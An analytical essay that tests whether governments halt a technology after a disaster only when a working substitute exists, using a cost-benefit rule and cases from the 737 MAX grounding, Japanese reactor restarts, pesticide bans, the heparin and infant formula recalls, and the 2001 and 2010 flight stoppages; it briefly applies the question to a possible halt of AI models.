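# Does a technology get halted after a disaster only when a substitute is ready?

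## What it means to halt a technology, and what counts as a substitute

After a serious accident, a government can take the technology out of use or let it keep running under stricter rules. One explanation is that governments stop a technology when something else can already do its job, and otherwise let it continue. Rival explanations are based on public fear, the search for someone to blame, and the strength of the industry.

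On 13 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the model's second crash in under five months. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators had not yet found a cause. The FAA based its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), on similarities between the crashes that called for more investigation.

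In June 2012, fifteen months after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, Japan's reactors were idle and Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda argued for restarting two of them, at the Oi plant in western Japan. He warned that Japanese society could not function if nuclear generation stayed off (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda*, 2012). *Japan PM renews plea for nuclear restart* (Ito, 2012) reports that he appealed to local authorities to allow the restart but did not order it. Both reactors were running again that summer.

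An obvious possible explanation for the difference is that airlines had other aircraft, while western Japan had too little other electricity to meet the summer peak. The scale of the harm does not explain it, because the government wanted to restart the reactors even though Fukushima had driven people from their homes and split public opinion. But the two cases also differ in country, in the time since the accident and in how much of an industry had stopped, so comparing them cannot show whether the availability of a substitute made the difference.

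### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call a disaster of this kind a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who used it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* for crises and disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that the term should cover only disasters, because only they happen at a definite time and place. He defines a potential focusing event as a rare, harmful event that affects a particular community and comes to the attention of elites and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects have unfolded. He has usually studied the two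 years after an event.

Kingdon also noticed that harm gets more attention when it happens all at once, as in an airliner crash, than when a larger number of deaths are spread over many car accidents. A second event soon after the first also makes people see a trend in what they might have dismissed as a fluke. The 737 MAX fits this pattern, since the FAA acted on the second crash and its resemblance to the first.

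But attention does not guarantee a change of policy. In Kingdon's account, change also requires someone to join three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarize these as the problems competing for attention, the ideas and solutions in circulation, and the political conditions of the day. Now and then a policy window opens, sometimes because of a disaster, and for a short period the three can be joined.

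A solution has to exist before the opportunity to adopt it arises. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon as saying that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." Attention moves on quickly, while a major proposal takes years or decades to become both workable and acceptable to enough people. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions that had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004. Birkland points out that the main legislation was already in force by then.

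This is close to the claim about substitutes, because in both accounts a government's options are limited by what exists at the time. But a policy can be ready when a replacement for the technology is not. To ground the 737 MAX, the FAA needed a legal power it already held and an order that fills two pages of the Federal Register. It could have written the same order if the 737 MAX had been the only airliner in the world, but whether passengers could still travel depended on how many other aircraft the airlines had.

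If no proposal is ready, attention fades and the status quo continues. A government can still order a halt before a replacement is ready, but power cuts or cancelled services later create pressure to reverse it. Japan faced that pressure by June 2012. Its reactors were already off, so restarting them was the change that needed a proposal and a political opening.

Kingdon's theory can fairly be read as already covering this case, since his idea of feasibility includes whether a measure would work as intended, and a halt with nothing to replace the lost service arguably would not. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that a halt was feasible is that it went ahead. Measuring the substitute's capacity before the decision, in seats or megawatts, avoids this problem.

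### Halts, tighter rules and the two levels

A halt is an order or decision that takes a technology out of use for days or longer, whereas tighter rules leave it in use. The FAA's order was a halt. Aircraft in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again, and the only exceptions were for flights without passengers, such as trips to storage or repair. The lasting response to the September 11 hijackings was tighter rules. Congress legislated on passenger screening and cockpit security, and the same types of airliner kept flying.

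Many cases move between a halt and tighter rules. Noda's government tied the Oi restart to 30 safety measures, some of which the operator had not yet completed, under provisional standards that a new regulator would revise. Any description of Japan's response therefore needs a date, because the halt of early 2012 had become, for two reactors, a set of tighter rules by August.

A slow decline differs from a halt, but the two are easy to confuse. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power was for practical purposes dead as an option by 1974. Many people credit the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with ending the growth of American nuclear power, but the decline was already under way, so the accident should not be counted as the cause of a halt.

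Halts also differ in scope. A product-level halt stops one model or type while competing products keep operating. The FAA's order was a product-level halt because it applied only to two nearly identical Boeing models. A technology-wide halt stops every product of a kind, such as all the reactors in a country. Governments can lift it piece by piece, as Japan did by judging each plant separately.

Comparing product-level halts with technology-wide ones is a poor test of the substitute claim, because a halted product nearly always has rivals that can replace it. Suppose governments turn out to be much readier to ground one aircraft type than to close all reactors. The availability of substitutes would explain that, but so would the fact that a narrow halt inconveniences fewer people, or that investigators can more easily trace a fault to a single design. The most informative cases are halts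 of a product that had no rival and technology-wide halts where replacements were plentiful.

### Four properties of a substitute

A substitute counts as working if, when the decision is made, it can deliver most of the halted technology's service at a cost people will accept. This depends on how much of the service it covers, how soon it can start, what it costs, and what dangers it brings. Noda addressed all four in his speech. His figures may favor a restart, since he was arguing for one, but they show what a government weighs.

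Noda said that nuclear power had supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity, and that the Kansai region, around Osaka, faced a gap of as much as 15 percent between supply and demand. People could have managed a few percentage points by saving power, he said, but even eastern Japan had not had to cope with a gap that large the summer before. In a region that had drawn 30 percent of its power from reactors, a 15 percent gap would mean that other power stations and energy saving had replaced only about half of the lost nuclear output. When a substitute covers part of the loss, restarting only some of the halted plants can be enough to fill the rest. The trade journal NEI Magazine reported that the two Oi units alone would cut the predicted shortage to less than 1 percent.

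Speed mattered because summer was weeks away. The government was also expanding renewable energy, but capacity added in later years could not help meet demand that August. A replacement that is not a substitute on the day of the accident can therefore become one five years later, so the definition of a substitute has to include the date of the decision.

Whether people accept a substitute that works depends on its cost. Burning more fossil fuel would raise electricity prices, which Noda expected to hurt small firms already struggling to survive and to drive industry away. He gave this as a reason not to limit the restart to the summer, so on his account fossil fuel was an inadequate substitute even in seasons when it could meet demand.

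A comparison that counts only the risks of the halted technology leaves out the dangers of relying on a substitute. Noda said that Japan got 70 percent of its oil from the Middle East and that dependence on imported fuel exposed the country to another oil shock. He also warned that power cuts would endanger lives.

Economists measure part of this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change and output stays the same. If gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to coal and power companies cut the ratio of gas to coal they burn by 20 percent, the elasticity is 2. If they cut the ratio by only 1 percent, it is 0.1. When the elasticity is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so a shortage of one leaves some of the other idle.

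In the standard model, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution stays constant however scarce an input becomes, output can survive the complete loss of an input if the elasticity is above one, but falls to zero if it is one or below. The elasticity is a limited guide to what a halt would do, because economists usually estimate it from moderate price changes, while a halt removes the input completely. It also tends to be higher over a decade than over a month, and it doesn't measure the substitute's dangers.

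### Replacement in research on technological decline

Historians and sociologists of technology have mostly studied how technologies arise, and they have not settled what part replacements play in ending them. Koretsky and Stegmaier call this focus an "innovation bias" in *Technologies in Decline*, a 2023 collection they edited with two colleagues. The editors argue that decline is not simply innovation in reverse, because ending a technology creates losers who resist and can leave behind waste and equipment that someone has to look after. Safety researchers have also paid little attention to decline, according to Bourrier in *Decommissioning Aging Installations and Declining Technologies* (2025). Her opening chapter, written with Eric Marsden, mentions a quieter version of the choice Japan faced, in which operators get permission to run ageing installations for longer because of economic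 or energy-supply concerns.

In his own chapter, Koretsky complains that scholars tend to confuse decline with substitution. He defines decline as a fall in the production or use of a technology until it occupies only a niche or disappears. This definition doesn't require a successor, so a technology can decline without being replaced. It can also stay in wide use after a successor arrives.

Frédéric Goulet examines that last possibility for pesticides in the same collection by Koretsky and Stegmaier. He defines an alternative technology as one that serves the same purpose by a different mechanism, without the same harmful effects. Politicians tend to make a ban conditional on such alternatives. In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to ban the weedkiller glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found." Goulet found in Argentina and Brazil that the spread of alternatives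 can help a problematic technology decline or help it persist. Biological pest control works more slowly than chemicals, often kills fewer of the pests, and is harder to store and transport. Many conventional farmers use it alongside chemicals, and the world market for pesticides keeps growing.

The substitute claim is complicated because someone has to judge whether an alternative is good enough, and people who want to keep using the technology can keep saying it isn't. Research on technological decline mostly covers changes that take years or decades, such as the end of leaded petrol, so it is weaker evidence about what a cabinet does in the week after a disaster.

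### Three answers and a question about AI

Three competing explanations could account for why some disasters lead to halts. If halts depend on working substitutes, they should happen mostly where substitutes are available, even when the public is only mildly alarmed, and halts imposed without substitutes should soon be reversed. If halts depend on fear, blame and political power, governments will sometimes halt technologies they cannot replace, and will sometimes spare replaceable ones because incumbents (the firms, workers, users and officials who benefit from a technology already in use) are strong enough to protect them. The third explanation is that halting a technology leads to the substitute, because people who have to do without the technology find other ways to manage. If that is right, the shortages officials predict before a halt should regularly turn out smaller than forecast.

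Withdrawing one AI model while its rivals keep running would resemble grounding one type of aircraft. Stopping all advanced models at once would be closer to closing every reactor, and an economy that had handed much of its work to AI might have no substitute equivalent to the other power stations. A disaster could then produce continuity pressure, meaning political demand to keep the technology running because stopping it would do more immediate damage. Noda made that argument about electricity, even though his country still got most of its power from other sources. For AI, the strength of the argument would depend on how much of the work people could still do without it.

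## The view that a working substitute decides

Fear and politics may determine how soon after a disaster officials consider halting a technology. On this view, whether they then halt it depends on whether a working substitute is available. A substitute could influence the decision through four mechanisms.

### How a substitute makes a halt easier

On this view, a substitute makes a halt more likely partly because it reduces the harm of stopping. When a manufacturer withdraws a drug, a hospital loses little if it can buy the same drug from another manufacturer, but otherwise its patients go untreated.

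A substitute also usually has an owner, who gains from the halt. In February 2022 the infant formula maker Abbott shut a plant in Sturgis, Michigan, over possible contamination. Its competitor Reckitt Benckiser had 34 percent of the US market before the closure and 56 percent by late May, according to testimony in FXEmpire's *Lawmakers grill U.S. FDA on response to Abbott baby formula safety*. Such a gain gives a rival reason to support a halt, or at least not to defend the company in trouble, though it doesn't show that Reckitt lobbied for a halt. Rivals that use the same suspect design or ingredient have reason to oppose a halt, because it might spread to them. So the motive to support a halt should be stronger when it covers a single product than when it covers a whole technology, where only firms outside the industry gain.

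Fear of blame can also lead regulators to wait for a substitute. A regulator may have to answer for more deaths if a dangerous product stays in use, or for a shortage if it is removed. A good substitute prevents the shortage. Without one, the shortage is more predictable than a second accident, since it follows within days or weeks and the accident may never happen. Robert Califf, who led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the Sturgis plant closed, had to answer to Congress on both counts. In *Infant Formula Crisis*, Califf (2022) defended the pace of the agency's inspection and then spent much of his testimony on the shortage.

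Finally, a substitute lets officials act before they know the cause of a disaster. Investigations take months or years, but suspicion is enough to justify a halt that causes little disruption. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, the cause was still under investigation and airlines had other planes to fly.

### A rule for when halting pays

Simple arithmetic connects these mechanisms. Suppose a technology provides a service worth V dollars a day, and a substitute can cover a share s of it. Each day of operation carries a probability p of a repeat disaster, which would do H dollars of harm. A one-day halt avoids an expected loss of p times H, or pH. It costs V(1 − s), the value of the service that nothing replaces. Halting therefore pays when

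pH > V(1 − s).

Take a service worth $100 million a day, a repeat disaster that would do $20 billion of harm, and a daily chance of 0.2 percent. The halt avoids $40 million of expected harm a day. It pays only if the unreplaced service is worth less than that, which means the substitute has to cover more than 60 percent. If V and H stay the same and p varies, the required share changes as follows:

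| Daily chance of a repeat (p) | Expected harm avoided per day (pH) | Share the substitute must cover (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | $0.2 million | more than 99.8% |
| 0.05% | $10 million | more than 90% |
| 0.2% | $40 million | more than 60% |
| 0.4% | $80 million | more than 20% |
| 0.6% | $120 million | none needed |

A substitute changes whether a halt is worthwhile only in the middle of this range. In the bottom row, the expected harm exceeds the value of the service, so a halt is worthwhile even if nothing replaces it. In the top row, a halt does more harm than good if the substitute falls short of the original service by just 0.2 percent, and few real substitutes come that close.

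The same numbers show why a substitute matters so much when the cause is unknown. Suppose investigators can say only that p is between 0.05 and 1 percent, so pH is between $10 million and $200 million. If a substitute covers 95 percent of the service, a halt costs $5 million a day and is worthwhile throughout that range. If it covers 30 percent, a halt costs $70 million a day, and officials would have to find out whether p is above 0.35 percent to know whether a halt is worthwhile.

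Any harm the substitute does counts as a cost of the halt. In the main example, harm of $10 million a day raises the required share from 60 to 70 percent. If the harm exceeds $40 million a day, even a full replacement does not justify the halt.

Tighter rules can also weaken the case for a halt. If they would halve the risk while the technology keeps running, a halt would remove only the remaining $20 million of risk, so the substitute would have to cover more than 80 percent.

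The rule is crude because it assumes that losing 10 percent of a service removes 10 percent of its value. The loss in value is smaller if people can keep what remains for the most important uses, and it can be much larger if other work stops without the missing part.

The rule is also hard to test against what governments do. Nobody can measure p directly, so a defender of the view can explain away any halt without a substitute by saying that the danger must have been very great. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the substitute changes, or differs between two products, while the suspected danger stays roughly the same.

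### Tests of alternatives in chemicals law

Chemical regulations have included versions of this rule. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* describes an early American one from 1964. The Secretary of the Interior directed staff to avoid using chlorinated hydrocarbons, the family of pesticides that includes DDT, on the department's lands unless no substitute was available.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that also phased out CFC refrigerants, has a more elaborate test for methyl bromide. Farmers use this gas to kill pests in soil and stored crops, and it damages the ozone layer. Developed countries had to give it up by 2005, but a government can ask the other parties for a critical-use exemption. It must show that losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.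 The market disruption corresponds to V(1 − s) in the rule, and the health and environmental condition covers the harm a substitute might do.

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries spray it against the insects that carry malaria and other diseases if safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available locally. A substitute sold in one country may be unavailable or too expensive in another. The parties review at least every three years whether the world still needs DDT for disease control.

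The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, goes further. When a company cannot adequately control the risks of one of the most hazardous listed substances, the European Commission may authorize a use only if its benefits outweigh the risks and there is no suitable alternative. A use whose benefits far exceed its risks can therefore lose its authorization if something else can provide those benefits. This follows from the rule, because V hardly matters when s is close to one.

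These laws are good evidence that lawmakers in many countries accept the principle. They are weaker evidence of how officials behave after a disaster, because they were written to make the availability of a substitute decisive and mostly deal with slow, diffuse harm. As with Macron's promise on glyphosate, someone still has to judge what counts as a substitute. A Canadian official quoted on openparliament.ca, a record of parliamentary proceedings, described the job as making sure that users still had something that did what the product had done.

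### DDT and mirex

The American ban on DDT fits the view fairly well. On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), canceled nearly all remaining uses, exempting public health, quarantine and a few minor crops. McGarity's *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (1994) reports that the agency could point to other insecticides that killed the same insects at slightly higher cost. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban until the end of the year to allow an orderly transition to substitute pesticides, according to the EPA's announcement, *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972).

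By then farmers had already moved away from DDT. Its use fell from 80 million pounds in 1959 to 13 million in 1971, so the ban removed much less than it would have a decade earlier. *This Day in History* attributes the drop partly to better alternatives and partly to insects' growing resistance. But the substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because two officials with the same substitutes available disagreed about the ban. The examiner who held the hearings on DDT recommended withdrawing every cancellation (Environmental Law Reporter 1974), and Ruckelshaus overruled him.

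EPA's next decisions on related pesticides follow the rule closely and show its weak point, which is that an official who underestimates s will keep a dangerous product in use for too long. According to McGarity, the agency canceled aldrin and dieldrin partly because heptachlor and chlordane could replace them for every economically important use. It then turned against heptachlor and chlordane, which had dangers of their own. But it let chlordane stay in use against termites because its staff doubted that industry could produce an acceptable substitute soon. McGarity thinks this was probably a mistake, since thousands of people were later exposed to chlordane through that use.

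Mirex is a much harder case for this view. The US Department of Agriculture sprayed this pesticide from old bombers across hundreds of southern counties to kill imported fire ants. The only other pesticide registered for the job was chlordane, which EPA was already trying to cancel. Yet in 1976 EPA and the other parties agreed to phase out all use of mirex over about two years. Officials at the agriculture department and EPA feared that the ants would spread unchecked. Lawyers for EPA and for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, predicted that companies would invent replacements once the government stopped giving mirex away. Four companies applied to register substitutes before the phase-out ended, and fifteen years later the ants had not spread much farther.

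A defender of the substitute view can point out that two years is a long time and that candidates were in development. *Mirex*, a risk-benefit evaluation written during the phase-out, lists four. One was methyl bromide, which governments later had to phase out too. Users also got mirex free, so the amount they sprayed is an inflated measure of its worth to them.

Still, none of the candidates was ready when the parties signed. Other events influenced the agreement more. Mirex caused cancer in laboratory mice, and an EPA survey found it in the body fat of many people in the treated states. Allied Chemical, its only manufacturer and the most important incumbent, stopped making pesticides after a contractor polluted the James River in Virginia with kepone, a related chemical that Allied had supplied. Mirex looks like better evidence that incumbents are powerful, and that stopping a technology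 leads to a substitute, than that the substitute has to come first.

### Heparin in 2008

The heparin case is closer to a controlled test than any of the pesticide cases, because the supply of the substitute changed within three weeks while the cause of the harm remained unknown. Heparin is a blood thinner, made from pig intestines, that doctors give before dialysis and heart surgery. Baxter and APP Pharmaceuticals each made about half of the American supply. In January 2008 the FDA began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients, and on 17 January Baxter recalled nine batches.

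As the reactions continued, Baxter told the FDA that it wanted to recall nearly all of its heparin, but the agency asked it to wait. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors, describes this exchange and dates the postponement to 8 February. Three days later the FDA (2008) explained to the press that a recall would cause "an immediate and severe shortage" of a drug that patients needed to stay alive. By then the agency had about 350 reports of adverse reactions and four reports of deaths, none of which matched the pattern of the allergic reactions.

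Baxter stopped making the vials most often involved but left those already in circulation. The FDA advised doctors to give the lowest dose possible, as slowly as possible, with resuscitation equipment at hand. These tighter rules took the place of a halt and probably cut the risk considerably, since nearly all the reactions had followed large doses given quickly.

Meanwhile the agency worked with APP to find out how much more heparin the company could make. On 28 February the FDA (2008) announced that APP could now supply the whole American market, and that Baxter would therefore recall its vials. Officials did not identify the contaminant, a modified form of chondroitin sulfate, until 17 March.

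The recall also covered a dilute product for flushing intravenous lines. Nobody had reported a reaction to it, but it contained the same active ingredient as the suspect vials. The rule predicts this step, because a slight suspicion is enough to halt a product when the service lost is small.

The evidence of danger had grown by 28 February. The FDA had 448 reports, including 21 deaths, and although most of the deaths seemed unrelated, four now fitted the allergic pattern. This might have led to a recall anyway, but the FDA gave supply as its reason on both dates. The power of incumbents can hardly explain the delay, because the manufacturer was asking for the recall and the FDA was delaying it.

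The auditors' review also shows how close the substitute came to failing. APP's main supplier in China was one of the manufacturers that other countries had linked to contaminated heparin. The FDA investigated and concluded that the heparin APP sold in the United States was clean. If the FDA had found contamination, APP's capacity would have been of little use, because replacing one contaminated drug with another doesn't reduce the risk. The agency remained worried about supply through the summer and used a faster process to approve another factory for APP that October, which shows that a regulator can increase s as well as measure it.

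How much the contamination harmed patients remains uncertain. The FDA later analyzed 94 reports of deaths in patients who had received heparin, but it could not tell whether contaminated heparin had caused any of them, because many of the patients were already gravely ill and the data were poor.

### Infant formula in 2022

Of these cases, the closure of Abbott's Sturgis plant fits the view least well, because production stopped even though the substitutes turned out to be too few. Between September 2021 and February 2022, the FDA learned of four infants who had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns, after drinking formula from the plant. Califf testified that the infection may have contributed to two deaths. Inspectors found the bacterium inside the factory, but none of the strains matched those from the two infants whose samples scientists could test. According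 to GBH's *Abbott reopens Michigan baby formula plant after flooding* (2022), Abbott maintains that its products did not cause the illnesses. The company stopped production in mid-February and announced a recall on 17 February, with the FDA's support.

Abbott had about 40 percent of the American formula market, and its Sturgis plant made about 40 percent of its product, so the plant supplied roughly a sixth of the country's formula. The other producers had little spare capacity, and there were few imports to draw on. The National Academies' *Vulnerabilities and Recommendations* (2024), part of a study that Congress commissioned after the shortage, found that three companies had held 88 percent of sales in 2021 and that less than 1 percent of formula came from abroad. It blamed the concentration of production in a few factories more than the small number of brands.

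National sales totals made the substitutes look better than they were. In the four weeks to 8 May, shoppers bought 12 percent more formula by volume than in the four weeks before the recall. But the share of products in stock fell from about 90 percent to 79 percent by mid-May. Some families were buying ahead. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) cites a survey of 178 families, a fifth of whom had at least four weeks' supply at home.

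The value of s also depended on where people lived. WIC, a federal nutrition program for low-income families, provides more than half of the country's formula, and each of its contracts normally covers a single brand. The National Academies' *Introduction* (2024) reports that Abbott held 32 of 70 contracts, which covered 45 percent of the infants in the program. Where Abbott held the contract, s was lower than the national figure when the recall began, and the government had to waive its own rules before parents could use their benefits on other brands.

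Officials may have partly misjudged the substitutes, but the FDA had warned since 2020 that trouble at a single factory could cause a shortage, and had asked Congress for powers to deal with it. It seems more likely that the agency considered a contaminated factory too dangerous to leave running, even if closing it meant a shortage. This fits the rule, but only if one accepts after the event that pH was high.

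Pressure to reopen the plant followed. Califf said the FDA chose to negotiate a binding agreement with Abbott rather than fight for a court order because of the company's market share. A court approved the agreement on 16 May. The plant restarted on 4 June, closed again after a flood, and reopened on 1 July. By then its output was less critical. Abbott said its other factories would produce 95 percent as much formula for the United States in June as the company had made in January. A substitute that had been missing at the time of the halt in February largely existed four months later.

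The best evidence for the view comes from the recall itself. The Sturgis plant also made formulas for infants with rare metabolic disorders, and it was the only source of many of these formulas. About 5,000 babies depended on the plant's specialty products, according to Fortune (2022). The FDA left the metabolic formulas out of the recall. Abbott held the stock for an outside review and then released it case by case to families whose doctors judged that the benefit might outweigh the risk of infection. The factory, the date and the suspected contamination were the same as for the ordinary formula, but these infants had almost nothing else to drink. Concern about harm alone would hardly have favored leniency, because they were already ill.

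ByHeart, which sold about 1 percent of American formula, is at the other extreme. On 7 November 2025 the FDA told the company about a cluster of infant botulism cases, and the next day it recalled two batches. ByHeart (2025) noted that the agency had not yet found a direct link to any formula. By 11 November the recall covered everything the company made, as CDC's *Infant Botulism Outbreak Linked to Infant Formula, November 2025* (2025) records. The outbreak put 48 infants in hospital, and none died. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) told parents that there was no concern about a shortage. Investigators were still looking for the root cause in June 2026.

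ByHeart's small market share made it easy to replace, but it also meant that the company had few customers and probably little political weight. A dominant producer is usually both hard to replace and politically powerful, so a regulator's reluctance to stop one could be due to either. Heparin is an exception, because the dominant producer wanted the recall.

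## The view that fear, blame and political power decide

Other scholars think substitutes matter less than fear, political alliances and the wish to avoid blame. The best evidence for this view is that governments stopped nearly all flying over much of a continent in 2001 and again in 2010, even though trains, buses and ships could replace only a fraction of it.

### Why officials might halt what they cannot replace

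Sudden mass deaths frighten people. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, calls unlikely events that kill many people at once "dread risks" and argues that people tend to avoid them. He notes that preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid hospitals because of them. The psychologist Paul Slovic told Science News that people tend to rely on their emotional reactions when they estimate risk. If voters judge danger this way, the quality of the substitute hardly affects what they demand. Politicians have a particular reason to listen to them when an election is close. Germany, for example, shut its oldest reactors in March 2011, days before a state election.

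Political allies can decide whether fear turns into policy. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared 12 established democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that a disaster is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches public opinion and major political allies back it. An industry that keeps the support of the main parties could therefore survive a frightening accident. This would help to explain why some countries responded to Fukushima by phasing out nuclear power while others continued to expand it (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019).

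Who can order a halt also matters, because an agency that can act alone doesn't have to win over the incumbents first. European states each control their own airspace, and Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic among them, cannot overrule them. *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013) describes how Britain's air traffic service banned all but emergency flights at midday on 15 April 2010. The government's crisis committee first met four days later.

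Finally, officials expect more blame for a crash they could have prevented than for a halt that proves unnecessary. *Risk, interest groups and the definition of crisis*, by the sociologists Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock (2013), examines this pattern during the ash cloud. Breaking Travel News quotes their conclusion that people blame regulators when things go wrong, especially if someone dies, but that without a crash Britain's aviation regulator was open to blame for being too cautious. The wish to avoid blame can therefore explain both why officials start a halt and why they end it, which makes the theory hard to refute.

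### American airspace in September 2001

On 11 September 2001 controllers in New York began stopping take-offs at 9:06 a.m., before any national order, according to the trade publication AIN (2007). FAA historian Chan writes in *Restrictions and Regulations* that the FAA had closed the national airspace by 9:45. The last commercial and private flights were down by 12:16 p.m., according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

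Officials already had the means to do this. They followed key parts of a Cold War plan for clearing the sky, though they didn't formally invoke it. The military had also grounded civil aircraft three times between 1960 and 1962 for air-defense exercises, once for 12 hours. But officials had no substitute for air travel. On a typical weekday 1.6 million passengers took 40,000 flights, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Greyhound, the intercity bus company, had 2,300 buses with 52 seats each, enough to carry about 7 percent of those passengers if every bus had been empty and made one trip. Amtrak's trains carried nearly twice their usual load once service resumed that evening. People on shorter trips could drive, but most long-distance travelers had no other way to reach their destinations in reasonable time.

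Airlines could resume flights at 11 a.m. on 13 September, about two days after the closure, from airports that met an 11-point security standard. A week after the attacks, only 60 percent of commercial flights had returned. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Impacts of the September 11, 2001, Terrorist Attacks* records 86,000 cancellations between 11 and 30 September. That total covers much more than the closure because it includes flights cancelled after the reopening. It omits flights that airlines withdrew more than seven days in advance.

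The airlines estimated that they lost $1.32 billion from 11 to 14 September, including cargo carriers' losses. GAO's *Financial Management* (2001) put the loss for passenger airlines at $988 million. The Joint Economic Committee Democratic Staff's *Assessing Losses for the Airline Industry and Its Workers* (2001) estimated losses of $815 million to $1 billion, below the airlines' figure because grounded airlines save fuel and some wages, and many of the cancelled flights would have lost money anyway. GAO expected passenger airlines to lose between $6.5 billion and $10.5 billion by the end of the year, so most of the expected losses would come after the halt, as passengers stayed away.

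The airlines had political influence. Within two days of the attacks, the House of Representatives had a $15 billion rescue bill before it, and on 22 September the president signed a law that gave the industry $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in loan guarantees. This influence brought the airlines money after the halt but did not prevent the halt. It probably could not have, since the FAA cleared the airspace within hours.

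### The ash cloud of April 2010

European governments began closing their airspace on 14 April 2010, after the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to erupt that morning and the wind blew its ash toward Europe. Nobody had died, so this case shows how governments respond to a threat, which may differ from how they respond to a disaster. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in an ash cloud over Indonesia and glided for 12 minutes before the crew restarted them. A KLM jet later lost all four over Alaska. Both planes landed safely, and by 2010 ash had never caused a crash.

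Airlines cancelled about 108,000 flights in a week, nearly half of European air traffic. The closures disrupted the plans of 10.5 million passengers and cost airlines more than $1.7 billion in revenue, according to Budd, Griggs and colleagues, in *A fiasco of volcanic proportions?* At the peak, the cancellations removed just under 30 percent of the world's scheduled passenger capacity, as IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) calculates. Alexander's chronology shows how traffic fell and recovered as the rules changed:

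| Date | Flights in Europe | Rule on ash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 April | 28,087 | First closures, in Norway and Scotland |
| 18 April | 5,204 | No flying where ash reaches 200 micrograms per cubic meter |
| 20 April | 13,101 | Limit raised to 2,000 micrograms |
| 22 April | 27,284 | Same limit, with nearly all airspace open |
| 11 May | Not given | Short flights allowed between 2,000 and 4,000 micrograms |

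Other transport fell far short. Alexander, one of the stranded travelers, found that prices on cross-Channel trains rose but capacity hardly did. Some passengers bought bicycles because the last ferry tickets were for cyclists only. Britain planned to fly people to Madrid, drive them to the port of Santander and bring them home on naval ships, but only returning soldiers and some civilians traveled that way.

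Pressure to reopen the airspace began almost at once. On 16 April *The Sun*, a British tabloid, printed claims that the closure was a "massive over-reaction." The airport operators' association estimated that it was costing British airlines and airports £130 million a day. Lufthansa, KLM and British Airways made test flights. Alexander thinks British Airways flew its 747 largely to provoke the government. This was during a British general election campaign, and the opposition leader, David Cameron, attacked the "muddle and confusion in government." Gordon Brown, the prime minister, replied that the government would "never be forgiven" if it had let planes fly into real danger.

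Fear of flying explains little of this, because the loudest complaints came from people who wanted to fly. Brown's defense fits the blame explanation much better. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *further reaction to Icelandic volcano*, warning against forgetting the intense scrutiny that follows an air disaster, particularly one that might have been avoided. Contrary to the usual account, the election gave politicians a reason to end the halt.

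Officials had some new evidence for raising the limit, but the pressure on them probably produced that evidence, or at least brought it forward by years. Experts had known of the danger for decades without agreeing on a limit, yet they agreed on one within a week once most of Europe's fleet was grounded. The test flights were encouraging, and manufacturers agreed to the new figure. Alexander reports that very serious engine damage appears to begin only at around 2 grams per cubic meter, a thousand times the limit of 20 April. But he also finds that neither 200 nor 2,000 micrograms had an adequate scientific basis. The day before Britain reopened, the president of the European pilots' association doubted that anyone had a definitive answer on whether flying was safe.

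### Deaths from a worse substitute

After September 2001 many Americans chose to drive even though the airlines were flying again. Air passenger miles were 20 percent lower in October than a year earlier, 17 percent lower in November and 12 percent lower in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, grew by 5.2 percent over those three months, compared with 1 percent earlier in the year.

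To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, the average excess in early 2001. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

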